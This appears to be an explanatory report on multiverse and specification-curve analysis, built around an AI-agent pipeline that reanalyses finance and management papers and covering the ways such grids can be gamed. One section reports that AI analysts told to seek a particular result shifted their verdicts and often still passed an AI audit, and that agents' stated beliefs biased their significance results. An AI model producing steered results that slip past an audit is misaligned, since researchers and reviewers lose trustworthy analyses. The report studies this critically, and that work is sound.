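Claims with stronger published results tended to have higher support shares. Among papers on the same experiment, a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) twice as large went with a support share about 14 percentage points higher. This is partly expected, since a result that barely passes the significance cutoff can fail after a small change to the analysis.

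Claims about the direct effects of an event also had more support than claims about its remote consequences. In the short-selling pilot, the direct effect is on short selling. Changes in stock prices and access to finance are one step removed, and changes in company investment are two. The mean support share was 65% for direct effects, 26% for effects one step removed and 22% for those further removed. This pattern makes sense because each step requires another assumption and another set of analysis choices, but only eight claims were about direct effects.

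The comparison of research designs has the same weakness. *Regression discontinuity* studies, which compare cases just above and below a cutoff, had a support share 25 points higher than studies that compare changes in treated and untreated groups. All eight regression discontinuity studies used the yearly revision of the Russell stock indexes. When Gao and Xiao compared the designs within that experiment, the difference was 19 points and was not significant.

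Claims about heavily reused experiments were no less robust on average, despite the worry that researchers will eventually find false effects if they test enough outcomes. Later papers on the same experiment did slightly worse than earlier ones. After adjusting for the other characteristics, their sign share was 2.9 points lower for every ten earlier papers. The difference fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant when Gao and Xiao left out the papers they had added to the original database.

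The support share was 8 points higher for papers in top journals than for papers in journals outside two standard rankings (p = .054), but this difference disappeared after adjustment. All the characteristics together, including which experiment a paper used, explained only 23% of the variation in the support share. Gao and Xiao tested many characteristics against four outcomes, so some of the weaker relationships may be due to chance.

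The support share was 20 points higher for claims where the agents found the authors' data or code. Authors who share their materials may do more robust work, or the agents may have reproduced their work better. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), a large project carried out by humans, found no correlation between robustness and data availability, which favours the second explanation.

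### Claims that depend on one choice

Gao and Xiao say a single choice decided the result when at least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option and no more than 10% did under another. This happened in 50 of the 306 directional claims (16%). The definition of the outcome was the most influential choice more often than any other.

One of the 50 papers studied a law that states adopted at different times. The paper's support share was 61% overall, but 100% with one estimator, 81% with a second and 2% with a third. All three estimators avoid using already-treated states as controls, so a reader can't dismiss the third result by blaming that problem and would need to find out why it differs.

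Large differences between options can also arise by chance when a grid has many choices, so Gao and Xiao shuffled the option labels. In the tutoring example, all four specifications that counted skipped questions as wrong were significant at p < .10, and none of the four that dropped the pupil were. The check would randomly reassign the three rules for skipped questions among the three results for each combination of the other choices. In about 7% of shuffles, one rule would still have four significant results and another would have none.

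Gao and Xiao shuffled the labels for each choice in each grid, recorded the largest influence of any choice, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median paper's most influential choice moved the support share by 23 points in the real grid and 7 points in the shuffled ones. The shuffled grids almost never had a choice that decided the result.

This is good evidence that the options mattered for these datasets. It doesn't show that the same choices would matter in new data, because the estimates stay fixed during the shuffling. If an option uses a smaller sample, its estimate may lose significance by chance, and the option would still look influential.

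### Moving away from the authors' specification

Gao and Xiao could identify the authors' own specification for 267 directional claims. They counted how many choices each of the other specifications changed, using the grids with the authors' options restored where these existed. The table gives the mean support share (p < .10):

| Choices changed | All 267 claims | 114 reproduced claims | 152 claims not reproduced |
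|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 81% | 14% |
| One | 36% | 64% | 15% |
| Two | 34% | 57% | 15% |
| Three or more | 28% | 47% | 14% |

Robustness tables in papers usually change one choice at a time. Among the reproduced claims, the support share was 64% when one choice changed and 47% when three or more changed. A result can therefore pass every check in a paper's robustness table and still fail when several choices change together.

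The decline could occur even if authors never searched for a favourable specification. Gao and Xiao counted a claim as reproduced only if the authors' specification was significant in the agents' data under the authors' test. When a specification is selected for being significant, similar specifications tend to be less significant, and the more choices an analyst changes, the less the new result shares the chance features that favoured the original. Journals that favour significant results create the same pattern across the literature.

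### Rival explanations for the low figures

The agents had to rebuild most of the finance datasets, so the low support may partly reflect their own mistakes. They reproduced 128 of 305 main estimates, or 42%. An estimate counted as reproduced if it had the published sign, a p-value of at most .10 by the authors' own method, and roughly the published size (usually within 25%). The success rate was 83% when the agents had the authors' data or code and 39% otherwise. Among the failures for which both sample sizes were available, 87% had a sample size that differed from the published one by more than 1%.

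Reproduced claims had a mean support share of 41%, compared with 14% for the rest. The 14% is hard to interpret because it mixes fragile findings with faulty reconstructions. The 41% may be too high, since a claim counted as reproduced only if its main estimate was significant. Even so, these claims failed in most of their specifications on average. The ten management papers averaged 26% with the authors' own data and a stricter cutoff, so poor reconstruction can't fully explain the low support.

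For 77 papers, the agents had to substitute at least one data source. Directional claims in these papers had a mean support share of 24%, almost the same as the 25% for the other papers. This suggests that substitution mattered little on average, but it doesn't show that rebuilt data are reliable, because the analyses of most of the other papers also used reconstructed data, often from newer versions of the original databases.

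Stricter inference is the main reason the reproduced claims in the table start at 81% rather than 100%. Changing the choices caused a larger drop, from 81% to 47%. Restoring the authors' rejected options recovered only a few points.

Low statistical power is harder to rule out. If a true effect is as large as one standard error, an unbiased estimate will have the right sign 84% of the time but will be significant in that direction at p < .10 only 26% of the time. A support share near 25% could therefore arise even if every specification were correct and the effect were real. But the observed sign share of 68% is well below 84%, so low power could explain both figures only if many of the true effects were close to zero.

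The human project by Brodeur and colleagues had much more favourable results. They computationally reproduced more than 85% of published claims, and 72% of significant estimates stayed significant with the same sign in robustness checks. The median effect was 99% of its published size. That 72% is probably best compared with the finance study's 64% for reproduced claims with one choice changed. Much of the gap between 72% and the finance study's 25% may therefore come from failed reproductions and from changing several choices at once, though the two projects also studied different papers. Brodeur and colleagues found that more experienced teams reported lower robustness, so the result depends on who does the checking even among humans.

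Gao and Xiao warn against treating their findings as "automated verdicts", because agents make mistakes and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether an alternative specification matters. A low support share shows that a claim depends on its analysis choices, but a true effect can also lose significance when an option adds noise or changes what the estimate measures. They expect no study to hold in every defensible specification, and argue that if referees demanded this, authors might report only the checks that pass.

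## What agreement across specifications proves

It is tempting to read a support share as a score for truth, so that a claim with 80% support is probably true and one with 10% is probably false. The argument for trusting a high share has three premises:

1. If a claim is true, it will hold in most defensible specifications.
2. If a claim is false, it will seldom hold in most of them, because many different analyses would have to go wrong in the same direction.
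3. This claim holds in most of them.

The claim is then probably true, unless it was very implausible to begin with. People who dismiss a claim for its low support rely only on the first premise.

Economists have long made a smaller version of this argument when they add and remove control variables to see whether an estimate changes. *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics* concludes that such checks, as researchers commonly run them, are neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a regression has captured a causal relationship. A multiverse analysis runs far more checks, but its specifications can still agree when none of them has captured the causal relationship, and disagree when one of them has.

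### Errors that every specification shares

Agreement between analyses is strong evidence when their errors are independent. If five laboratories each collect their own data on an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that all five get a significant result in the predicted direction is 0.025⁵, or about one in 100 million. The specifications in a multiverse use the same data, so a chance pattern that distorts one result usually distorts many.

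Simonsohn (2016), in *P-hacked Hypotheses Are Deceivingly Robust*, demonstrated this with a finding that had to be false. He searched the 2010 General Social Survey, a large US survey, until he found that respondents with odd ID numbers were about 11 percentage points more likely to read their horoscope than those with even numbers (p < .01). The ID numbers can't have caused this difference, because the survey assigned them after respondents could have read a horoscope, and respondents didn't know their numbers. Yet the estimate barely changed as Simonsohn added control variables.

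By chance, more horoscope readers had received odd numbers. A control variable can remove such a gap only if it is related to both horoscope reading and the ID number, and nothing is closely related to an arbitrary ID number. The problem lay in how Simonsohn had chosen the hypothesis, and every specification tested that same hypothesis. He calculates that a researcher who tests six false hypotheses on one dataset has a 26% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁶). A multiverse analysis of the hypothesis that produced the significant result starts after that selection. The joint test doesn't correct for the selection either, because it is also run on a hypothesis that has already been chosen.

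Simonsohn allows one exception, for false findings that come from a poor specification, such as one that omits a confounder, rather than from chance. Alternative specifications may expose these.

Bad measurement can also affect every specification. Suppose the tutors in the school lottery marked the maths tests themselves and gave their own pupils scores that were 0.3 standard deviations too high on average. All 12 specifications use those scores, so they will tend to show a benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations even if tutoring does nothing. A larger sample would make this false benefit more statistically significant without correcting it. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their agents can't establish whether a paper's original measures are valid, or recover decisions that nobody recorded during data collection.

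### Paper J

Paper J had the third-highest support share of the ten management papers, at 47% (p < .05). It studies how an action by individual units affects a later outcome, using a matched and reweighted comparison group. But 90 of the 91 supporting specifications failed Gao and Xiao's placebo test, because they also showed an "effect" on outcomes from before the action. In the version of the tutoring example where families sign up, the same test would show that the tutored pupils were 0.4 standard deviations ahead the year before.

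The 47% is also an average of two very different rates. Of the 192 specifications, 96 compared each unit with itself over time, and only one of those (1%) supported the claim. Of the other 96, 90 (94%) did. The comparison within units was the only one that did well on the placebo test, and its estimate was close to zero (p = .76) after the agents repaired the sample.

Another check would have been falsely reassuring. In the published analysis, one control observation had nearly all the weight in the comparison group. When the agents limited the weights, the estimate kept 70 to 90% of its size, so an author could have reported that the result was robust to reweighting.

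Gao and Xiao list five ways a conclusion can fail: on its sign, size, or significance, on a check of the research design, or on the estimand. The support share covers only sign and significance. By that measure, Paper J (47%) looks better than Paper A (30%), even though all of Paper A's estimates were positive and its placebo checks found no problems.

### Whether robust claims hold up in new data

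If agreement within one dataset were strong evidence of truth, robust claims should usually replicate. SCORE, a large US-funded programme, studied both robustness and replication in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) reports the robustness part, in which at least five analysts reanalysed the original data for each of 100 published claims. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. For 80% of the claims, more than half of the analysts reached the original conclusion.

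Other SCORE researchers collected independent data to test 164 papers, and only 49% replicated, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The typical correlation in these replications fell by 60%, from 0.25 to 0.10, while the median effect in the reanalyses fell by about a fifth, from 0.43 to 0.35 standard deviations. If chance had inflated many of the original estimates, we would expect effects to shrink less in the reanalyses, because they reuse the samples that produced the inflated estimates.

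The comparison is rough because the two parts covered different sets of papers and a replication can fail for reasons specific to the replication. More direct evidence comes from a SCORE preprint by Abatayo and colleagues, who found that different measures of a claim's repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. However, five analysts give only a rough measure of robustness, which would weaken any correlation.

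### What low support shows

A true claim should hold in most defensible specifications only if those specifications are precise enough to detect it. Suppose an offer of tutoring raises maths ability by 0.3 standard deviations. The grid has two outcome measures, a full test that measures ability without error and a short quiz in which only a quarter of the variance reflects ability. The quiz's noise halves the measured effect to 0.15 standard deviations. An exclusion rule either keeps all 400 pupils or removes half at random.

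| Outcome | Pupils | Expected z | Chance of a significant positive result (p < .05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 400 | 3.0 | 85% |
| Full test | 200 | 2.1 | 56% |
| Short quiz | 400 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Short quiz | 200 | 1.1 | 18% |

Over many repetitions of the study, the support share would average 48%, even though tutoring works and no specification has the wrong sign on average. The sign share would average 94%. A grid with more noisy options would have an even lower support share.

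Paper G shows that a small difference in p-values can separate a high support share from a low one. Its support share was 17%. The published analysis had a p-value of .033 under the designated inference. When Gao and Xiao's agents corrected a problem in how the sample had been built, the p-value rose to between .051 and .098, depending on the correction. At a cutoff of p < .10, all those corrected versions would have supported the claim. Across all of the paper's estimates, 95% had the published sign, but the median was 60% of the published estimate, so there is more reason to doubt the size of the effect than its direction.

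*Exogeneity and Robustness* (Chen and Pearl, 2015) points out that wrong control variables can also make a true claim look fragile in a robustness test. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reexamined three well-known multiverses, keeping only specifications that fit a causal theory someone was prepared to defend. One result still looked fragile. Another multiverse had been unstable because it included specifications that no such theory justified. The third result, which had been judged fragile, now looked robust.

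Low support weakens a paper that relied on statistical significance, because it shows that the data establish less than the paper reported. To show that any effect is too small to matter, a critic needs estimates from sound specifications that are close to zero and precise enough to rule out larger effects.

### Why the support share is not a probability

The probability that a claim is true depends partly on how plausible it was beforehand and how often false claims do equally well. As an invented example, suppose 50% of true claims and 4% of false ones reach a support share of 80%. In a field where 10 of every 100 claims are true, five true claims and an average of 3.6 false ones will reach that share, so a claim that reaches it has a 58% chance of being true. In a field where half the claims are true, the chance is 93%.

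The 4% is hard to estimate. It would be almost zero if the specifications were independent, and it rises as they overlap more or share a bias. If researchers pick hypotheses because they came out significant, as Simonsohn did with ID numbers, false claims may reach 80% nearly as often as true ones, and the share is then very weak evidence. Readers can't tell from the grid how researchers found their hypothesis.

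Rohrer and colleagues discuss the "illusion of probability", a term visualization researchers use when readers take the most frequent result in a multiverse to be the most likely. The alternative is to treat every result as possible, however rare. The 12 tutoring results, with z-values from −0.6 to 2.9, would then leave open whether tutoring has any effect. This reading makes sense only if every specification is justified, and Rohrer and colleagues admit that it is unattractive to authors because journals prefer clear confirmation.

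*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports a specification curve in which 198 of 200 estimates are negative. It uses the curve only to describe how the estimates vary in sign and size, and doesn't count significant results as evidence, because the specifications depend so heavily on one another. Hullman (2026), in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, expects such restraint to matter more now that an AI agent can build a multiverse from almost any paper. Otherwise, she warns, science may get "comprehensive tests of whether results align with questionable heuristics at scale".

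### Three uses of a multiverse

Whether these problems matter depends on what the multiverse is for. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses, which demand increasingly more of the specifications.

For *reflection and critique*, a multiverse shows the results a research team could have reported. It needs only options that the team might plausibly have chosen, as in the reanalysis of the fertility study. This use fails when readers mistake the team's habits for the best ways to answer the question.

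When used for *persuasion*, a multiverse is a large robustness check that answers criticism in advance. Rohrer used one in 2017 to argue that birth order has little to do with narrow personality traits such as risk-taking. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference, and the curve showed which specifications someone could pick to claim otherwise. A multiverse can persuade only if its results are fairly unanimous and readers accept the specifications. Orben and Przybylski's multiverse on technology and teenagers did not persuade Twenge and colleagues. Authors can also leave out a multiverse that doesn't help their case. A claim that an effect is negligible requires precise estimates as well as a lack of significance.

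Researchers use a multiverse for *inference* when they want to find out what is true but don't know how best to analyze the data. They must then justify every specification, use the same estimand in all of them, and choose a statistical summary that is valid for the whole set. Rohrer and colleagues think researchers often use a multiverse because it seems to spare them from stating the causal assumptions they need to choose control variables. They also warn that the number of analyses can create false certainty. They compare a multiverse to the textbook standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), which ignores dropout and measurement error but is still a useful baseline if nobody takes it too seriously.

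Other researchers do want to draw inferences from the curve, and Simonsohn and colleagues developed the joint test to allow this. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) proposes a Bayesian extension and applies it to Orben and Przybylski's data. Contrary to their conclusion, it finds associations between certain technologies and well-being that are large enough to matter in practice, and stark differences between parents' and teenagers' reports. It doesn't claim that technology causes these differences.

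The two camps disagree less than it seems. A joint test can legitimately show that chance alone is an unlikely explanation for a set of results. Rohrer and colleagues object mainly to moving from that finding to a claim about the world. Three teams have now analyzed the data on teenagers with specification curves and reached different conclusions, partly because they asked different questions. This supports Rohrer and colleagues' caution.

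### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has good support only if it has passed a *severe* test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. Mayo (2016), in *For Statistical Transparency*, applied this to the fertility study. She asked how likely the researchers were to find no path to a significant result if fertility had no effect on voting. That probability should be high, and every extra choice open to the researchers lowers it.

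Mayo wasn't sure how to compute it from a multiverse. She suggested working out how often a given number of specifications would be significant by chance, allowing for the dependence between them. The joint test does something close to this. But the calculation also has to account for the search for a hypothesis. In Simonsohn's example, a researcher who tests six false hypotheses has a 74% chance of finding no significant result. With 60 independent hypotheses, that chance falls to 5%.

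Severity helps explain why agreement is good evidence against some errors and no evidence against others. A multiverse that varies the outlier rule would probably have exposed a result that depended on that rule, so an author who finds agreement may say that the result doesn't depend on it. The same multiverse could not have exposed lenient marking by tutors.

Mayo also thought Steegen's team was too mild in saying that readers should reserve judgment. She would try to "falsify the test", that is, to show that the study doesn't measure what it claims to. For example, researchers could ask the women in the high-fertility group about their voting preferences again when they were less fertile. If their answers were the same, there would be little point in arguing about specifications.

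### Whether agents need new experiments

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that repeated attempts narrow the possibilities when an AI agent writes software, because it can run each version and discard those that fail. An agent that keeps reanalyzing one dataset gets no such correction, they say, and its extra analyses mostly add plausible explanations. They conclude that only new experiments, controls and replications can narrow the hypotheses, and that an agent's findings should count as hypotheses until those are done.

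Two agents analyzed the same US health survey with opposite goals. The first aimed to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the second aimed to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods. For each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre, the first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points on a depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023), and the second estimated a change of +0.005 points (−0.050 to 0.060).

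Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting, but the second interval contains the first estimate and is more than twice as wide. The second agent may have succeeded largely by choosing a less precise analysis, much as the short quiz hid the benefit of tutoring. Even if both agents had found the same association, the reason could be that depressed people spend less time in the sun. More specifications of the same comparison wouldn't settle that, but a trial that assigned vitamin D at random could.

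Still, existing data can sometimes narrow the hypotheses. The placebo test on Paper J did so by checking a period in which a real effect and a pre-existing difference would look different. Simonsohn recommends similar tests when nobody can repeat a study. When he studied how a safety rating changed the prices of infant car seats on eBay, a referee pointed out that a real effect should be stronger for new seats, since the magazine behind the rating advised against buying used ones. The effect was stronger for new seats, and there would be no reason to expect that pattern if the original finding were due to chance.

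Simonsohn also suggests testing a different prediction of the same theory, chosen so that the same accident of chance wouldn't produce both results. To test whether odd ID numbers make people seek unusual sources of information, one could check whether respondents with odd numbers also prefer blogs to academic articles. Checking whether they consult tarot readers would be useless, because a chance surplus of superstitious people among them would produce both the original result and this one.

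Fa and Culjak also want agents to focus on trying to disprove a claim, and they cite POPPER, a system that designs a sequence of such tests. But POPPER works only with existing databases, so it can't rule out an error in all the available data.

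## How a full multiverse can still be gamed

Whoever chooses the specifications in a multiverse can choose them to get a particular result. Bertran and colleagues count "selective construction of the multiverse" among the field's persistent problems. Authors usually want a high support share, but critics and authors who claim that something has no effect may want a low one. Most of the methods below can either raise or lower the share, and each can also happen by accident.

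### Omitting options

One of the finance papers that Gao and Xiao examined, on a state law, had results that depended almost entirely on the choice between three estimators. Leaving one of them out would have changed its support share considerably:

| Estimators in the grid | Support share (p < .10) |
|---|---|
| Imputation (100%), stacked (81%) and group-time (2%) | 61% |
| Imputation and stacked | about 91% |
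| Imputation and group-time | 51% |
| Stacked and group-time | about 42% |

All three estimators are respectable, so a grid with only the first two would give a reader no reason for suspicion. Readers will notice an omitted option only if they know the method and realize it is missing.

Options left out by accident probably matter less than options left out on purpose. Gao and Xiao picked one varied choice in each grid at random, split its options into two halves, and calculated the support share from each half. Across the 306 directional claims, the two sets of shares correlated at 0.87, so papers that looked robust in one half usually looked robust in the other. This result may not apply to deliberate omissions, because those aren't chosen at random.

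The usual defence is to pool lists of options from several models. Gao and Xiao report that in every case they observed in the ten-paper study, an omitted option made the second model's results more favourable to the published claim. Their main example is Paper I, where the OpenAI model never listed the control for drift. They don't say how many such cases there were, and only one of the four conflicting verdicts came from an omission, so this is weak evidence of a general tendency. An omission can also have the opposite effect, since leaving out an option under which the claim holds would make the claim look weaker.

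Pooling the models' lists helps catch what a single model misses. An author can still delete a line from the pooled list, so each model's original list has to be public too.

### Adding near-copies

Suppose a grid has two estimators, each used in the same number of specifications. One supports the claim in 90% of its specifications and the other in 10%, so the support share is 50%. The author now adds three slight variants of the first estimator, each of which also supports the claim 90% of the time:

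(4 × 90% + 10%) / 5 = 74%

A critic who added three near-copies of the second estimator would get 26%. In both cases the grid is two and a half times as large as before and looks more thorough.

Readers can sometimes spot near-copies on a specification curve, where their marks form almost identical rows, but not from the support share.

Removing exact duplicates is easy. Gao and Xiao's rubric merges options that are the same calculation under different names. For some papers, they also counted identical estimates only once, which made little difference. Paper I had 168 specifications but 159 distinct estimates, and about 10% supported the claim either way. In Paper E, the sign share fell from 22% to 21%.

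Near-copies pass that check because their estimates differ slightly. A stronger defence is to average within each family of similar options first, and then across families. In the example, this gives 50% no matter how many copies the author adds. Somebody has to decide what counts as a family, but resampling the data to see which options' estimates almost always move together makes that decision less arbitrary.

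The joint test is less vulnerable to near-identical specifications than the support share is. They don't raise the test's false-positive rate, provided the author chose the grid without knowing the results, because every shuffled dataset is analyzed with the same specifications as the real one.

### Choosing which choices to vary

The median finance paper had 26 analysis choices, and the median grid varied six of them. The number of ways to pick six choices out of 26 is

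26! / (6! × 20!) = 230,230

The pipeline allows a grid to vary four to eight choices, which raises the number of possible grids from 230,230 to about 2.5 million. Neither figure includes the different ways to fix the remaining choices. Each of the 230,230 grids has 20 fixed choices, and if each of those had just two acceptable options, there would be about a million versions of every grid.

Many of these grids would probably give similar results, but somebody looking for a favourable result needs only one grid that gives it. In the state-law paper, a grid that used only the imputation estimator would have a support share of 100%, and one that used only the group-time estimator would have 2%. Either grid could vary half a dozen other choices. Both curves would look stable, because the second most influential choice in the real grid moved the support share by only 17 percentage points.

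A careful reader can use the validator's written reasons for its fixed choices to decide where to look, but can't learn from them what would have happened under another option. A check that needs little computation would be to start from one baseline specification and change one choice at a time. The median paper had 215 options, 26 of which the baseline would already use. Running each of the other 189 once would take about as many specifications as the median grid of 192. This check would expose an estimator held at a convenient option, but it would miss choices that matter only in combination.

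Another possibility is to draw 200 specifications at random from all valid combinations. Nobody would have to decide which choices to vary, and a support share near 25% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. But agents would have to program and check a hundred or more options, instead of the 15 or so a typical grid needs, and some random combinations would make no sense.

### Rating unwelcome options invalid

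An author can also remove an option by finding something wrong with it, which usually isn't hard because most methods have published critics. In three of the ten management papers, the validator rated the authors' own headline choice invalid, each time for a standard statistical reason.

A separate validator's record helps only if the report includes it. Readers can then dispute the validator's ratings, but they can't do this for an option that nobody listed.

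Restoring the authors' excluded options in the finance study raised the mean support share by only three points. This is reassuring about those validators, who had no stake in the papers, but less so about an author who rates the options, because rejecting one well-chosen option may be enough to skew the result for a single paper.

The companion grid that Gao and Xiao used for this comparison is a good defence, but it restores only the options that the original authors used. If a validator wrongly rejects an alternative they never tried, such as a critic's preferred control variable, that option stays out of both grids. A fuller check would run every rejected option that can be estimated and report the results separately, with those options labelled as rejected. Mixing these results into the main grid would bring back the bad specifications that the ratings are supposed to remove.

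### Choosing the inference method

The share of specifications that support a claim can change with the significance test, even when the estimates stay the same. In Paper G, 17% of the specifications supported the claim (p < .05) under the designated wild cluster bootstrap, compared with 25% under conventional clustered standard errors. In Paper D, the share across both outcomes was 43% under the designated test and 54% when the agents adjusted the placebo distribution for a trend.

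Technical settings can matter as much as the method. Paper D's test compared the real policy date with 50 placebo dates, so its smallest possible p-value was .02. With only 15 placebo dates, no p-value could fall below .06, and the support share at p < .05 would be zero no matter how strong the effect was.

Tests that use random draws also depend on the *seed*, the number that starts the computer's random sequence. If the exact p-value is .06 and the analyst uses 500 draws, about 15% of seeds will give a p-value below .05. An analyst who tries ten seeds has about an 80% chance of finding at least one that does.

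In the finance study, the validator therefore records the method, the number of draws and the seed before any grid estimates are computed, which prevents anyone from changing them later. Readers still learn only which method was chosen, not what the alternatives would have shown, so when statisticians disagree about which of two tests is right, the report should give the results of both. Gao and Xiao's validator did this for Paper H, requiring the bootstrap result alongside the result of its own designated test.

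### Adding noise to hide a real effect

A critic who wants a sound finding to look fragile can add imprecise options. In the earlier example with 400 pupils, a full maths test had an 85% chance of giving a significant positive result (p < .05), and a short, noisy quiz had a 32% chance. A grid with only the full test has an expected support share of 85%. Adding one such quiz lowers the share to about 59%, and four quizzes lower it to about 43%.

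Trying every combination of indicators quickly multiplies the number of noisy measures in a multiverse. Del Giudice and Gangestad describe a 2019 study of children's gender identity that had five indicators, such as which toys and clothes a child preferred. The researchers ran a multiverse with each indicator alone and every possible combination, which made 31 measures, only one of which used all the information. As one would expect, measures with more indicators tended to give larger or more precise estimates.

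Controlling for a second measure of the same concept has a similar effect. Suppose two questionnaires each correlate 0.8 with a trait, and the trait correlates 0.3 with some outcome. Each questionnaire by itself has a correlation of 0.24 with the outcome. The questionnaires correlate 0.64 with each other, so if both go into one regression, each standardized coefficient falls to

0.24 / (1 + 0.64) ≈ 0.15

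because each questionnaire now gets credit only for what the other one misses. In a sample of 200 people, the expected z falls from about 3.5 to 1.6, and a clearly significant result disappears.

Del Giudice and Gangestad call multiverses that hide true effects in this way "black holes". They worry that such an analysis looks authoritative because of its size.

This kind of manipulation is fairly easy to see on a full specification curve, because the noisy options have wide confidence intervals and estimates that sit closer to zero but seldom change sign by much. Reporting the support share and typical standard error for each option would make it even easier to spot. Del Giudice and Gangestad's rule against options that are much less precise than the others would also help, but an author could use it to justify dropping an inconvenient option, so whoever applies the rule has to do so before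 seeing the estimates.

### Steering the agents by prompt

When Bertran and colleagues told AI analysts to search for a particular result, the verdicts shifted sharply, and 43% of the runs under the strongest instruction still passed the AI audit. If runs pass independently at that rate, a user who launches five has a 94% chance of at least one passing.

A stated belief can also affect results, especially their statistical significance. In Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment, agents with opposing beliefs reported average z-values that differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for human teams with opposing views.

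Prompts can also influence a pipeline that lists options in advance. The validator in the ten-paper study had instructions to "be adversarial". With instructions to respect the conventions of the field, it might well have accepted more of the authors' choices, and either wording would look reasonable in an appendix. Gao and Xiao used the same prompt templates for all ten papers, so nobody could adjust the wording to suit one of them.

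One file differs between papers. It names the published claim and the estimate to test, which Gao and Xiao call the pipeline's most consequential human input. In Paper D, the support share was 78% for the first outcome and 7% for the second (p < .05). By convention, Gao and Xiao use the first column of a paper's headline table.

None of this is visible in the results. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts, just as they publish code and data. They compare their personas to ordinary conversation with a coding assistant, in which asking for supporting evidence, especially repeatedly, could steer the answer. Publishing the final prompt would reveal such a request, but not the earlier prompts that gave disappointing answers.

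### Choosing the summary statistic

Even an honest grid gives its owner several numbers to choose from. Averaged over the directional claims in the finance study, the figures were:

| Specifications counted | Mean share |
|---|---|
| Published sign, any p-value | 68% |
| Published sign and p < .50 | 50% |
| Published sign and p < .10 | 25% |
| Published sign and p < .01 | 11% |

Researchers use significance cutoffs of both .10 and .01, and the share of specifications that support the claim is more than twice as high at .10 as at .01. An author could truthfully write that 95% of the specifications for Paper C gave estimates in the published direction, and a critic that 3% supported the claim at p < .05.

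This is the easiest form of manipulation to defeat. If the authors publish a file with the estimate, standard error and p-value from every specification, anyone can calculate the other summaries in a few minutes. Choosing the summary and cutoff in advance also helps, especially when most readers will see only the abstract.

### Running several multiverses and publishing one

Ten complete runs on one paper would cost about $560 at the ten-paper study's median price of $56 per run. The variation between runs is unknown, but if the support share averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest share in ten runs would average about 55%.

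Switching models can make a larger difference. For Paper I, the OpenAI model's support share was 46% and Claude's was 10% (p < .05). The paper's authors could publish the first result and a critic could publish the second, each with full documentation of the run.

The m-value has the same weakness because a whole reference distribution costs only about $100 and repeated runs may give different numbers, as Miao and colleagues warn. They ask for the setup to be reported, which stops someone from quietly changing it between runs but doesn't reveal how many runs there were.

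Logs have the same limit, since a complete log of one run can't rule out others. A ban on repeated runs would be impractical, because some runs have to be discarded for good reasons. In the finance study, Gao and Xiao discarded outputs from 35 of the 324 runs. They moved the files to folders the agents couldn't read and published counts of the main kinds of failure.

A better defence is to register the run, including the model and the prompts, before it starts and to promise to publish the result. The strongest is to have somebody else do the run, because the author then can't choose which of the results become public. Miao and colleagues suggest that reviewers could resample the analyses from the same data with the same procedure.

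### When the builder already knows the results

Several of these defences depend on fixing the grid and the test before anyone estimates the specifications. This works against an agent that would adapt its choices as results come in. It works much less well against authors who have spent a year with their data and know which options weaken their finding. They can specify a favourable grid in advance, follow it exactly, and truthfully report that they made no changes.

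At each check, the finance pipeline records a *hash* of the important files, which is a short code calculated from their contents. In practice, any edit changes the hash. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the grid after the check, but not what the builder knew beforehand.

The builder can also game a multiverse without knowing every specification's result. Miao and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict whether a specification's estimate would be positive, using only a description of its choices. Given one positive and one negative specification from outside its training data, the model ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. An author who had run part of a multiverse could use such a model to assemble a one-sided grid from specifications that nobody had run yet. An auditor could use it to check whether a paper's combination of choices made its conclusion predictable.

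Gao and Xiao's validators were only partly blind. In the finance study, they saw both the published estimate and the reproduced one before they built the grid, and they could run small checks on the data to settle a rating. They needed some of this information to do the job. A validator trying to protect or damage a claim could have used what it saw, although this was much less than a full set of results.

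A model may also recall the paper or a critique of it from training, which no reading ban can prevent. For a new study, the cleanest solution is to fix the grid before anyone collects the data. For an old study, a model whose training data end before the paper first appeared would help, but such a model will often be too weak for the work. Otherwise, the best protection is to have more than one party build a grid.

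### Letting a critic build the grid

A critic has no reason to leave out options that hurt a claim, but may add noisy measures, reject the authors' best method or pick an unusually strict test. Letting a critic choose all the options would therefore replace the authors' bias with the critic's.

It seems better for the authors and a critic to each build a grid, under the same size limits and without seeing the other's. The report should then show both grids, so that readers can compare them and see which options caused any difference in results. If the support share was 80% in the authors' grid and 20% in the critic's, reporting only the 50% average would hide that disagreement.

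A claim that survives in a hostile critic's grid is probably robust to the choices in it, while one that fails in its own authors' grid is doubtful. If each side's grid favours that side, readers still have to judge the arguments for particular options, but they know which options to argue about.

All of this requires access to the data. The management journal's archive made that easy for Gao and Xiao, but finance journals allowed some licensed datasets to be used only for verifying the published results, so the agents couldn't build the grids from them. Some journals' websites also blocked the agents from downloading code that the authors had shared. A human critic could get around the blocked downloads but not the limits on using the data.

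### What authors gain by staying silent

The finance papers did not discuss 42% of the choices that most threatened their claims. For another 27%, they discussed the issue but not the option that drove the result. This isn't mainly because better methods appeared later. When Gao and Xiao left out choices that involved newer estimators in papers from 2018 or earlier, the 42% fell only to 41%.

Many authors had probably never tried the alternatives, and journals limit space, so these figures don't show that they hid anything. But an author who knows that an alternative would weaken the result has little reason to mention it, since a referee may never think of it.

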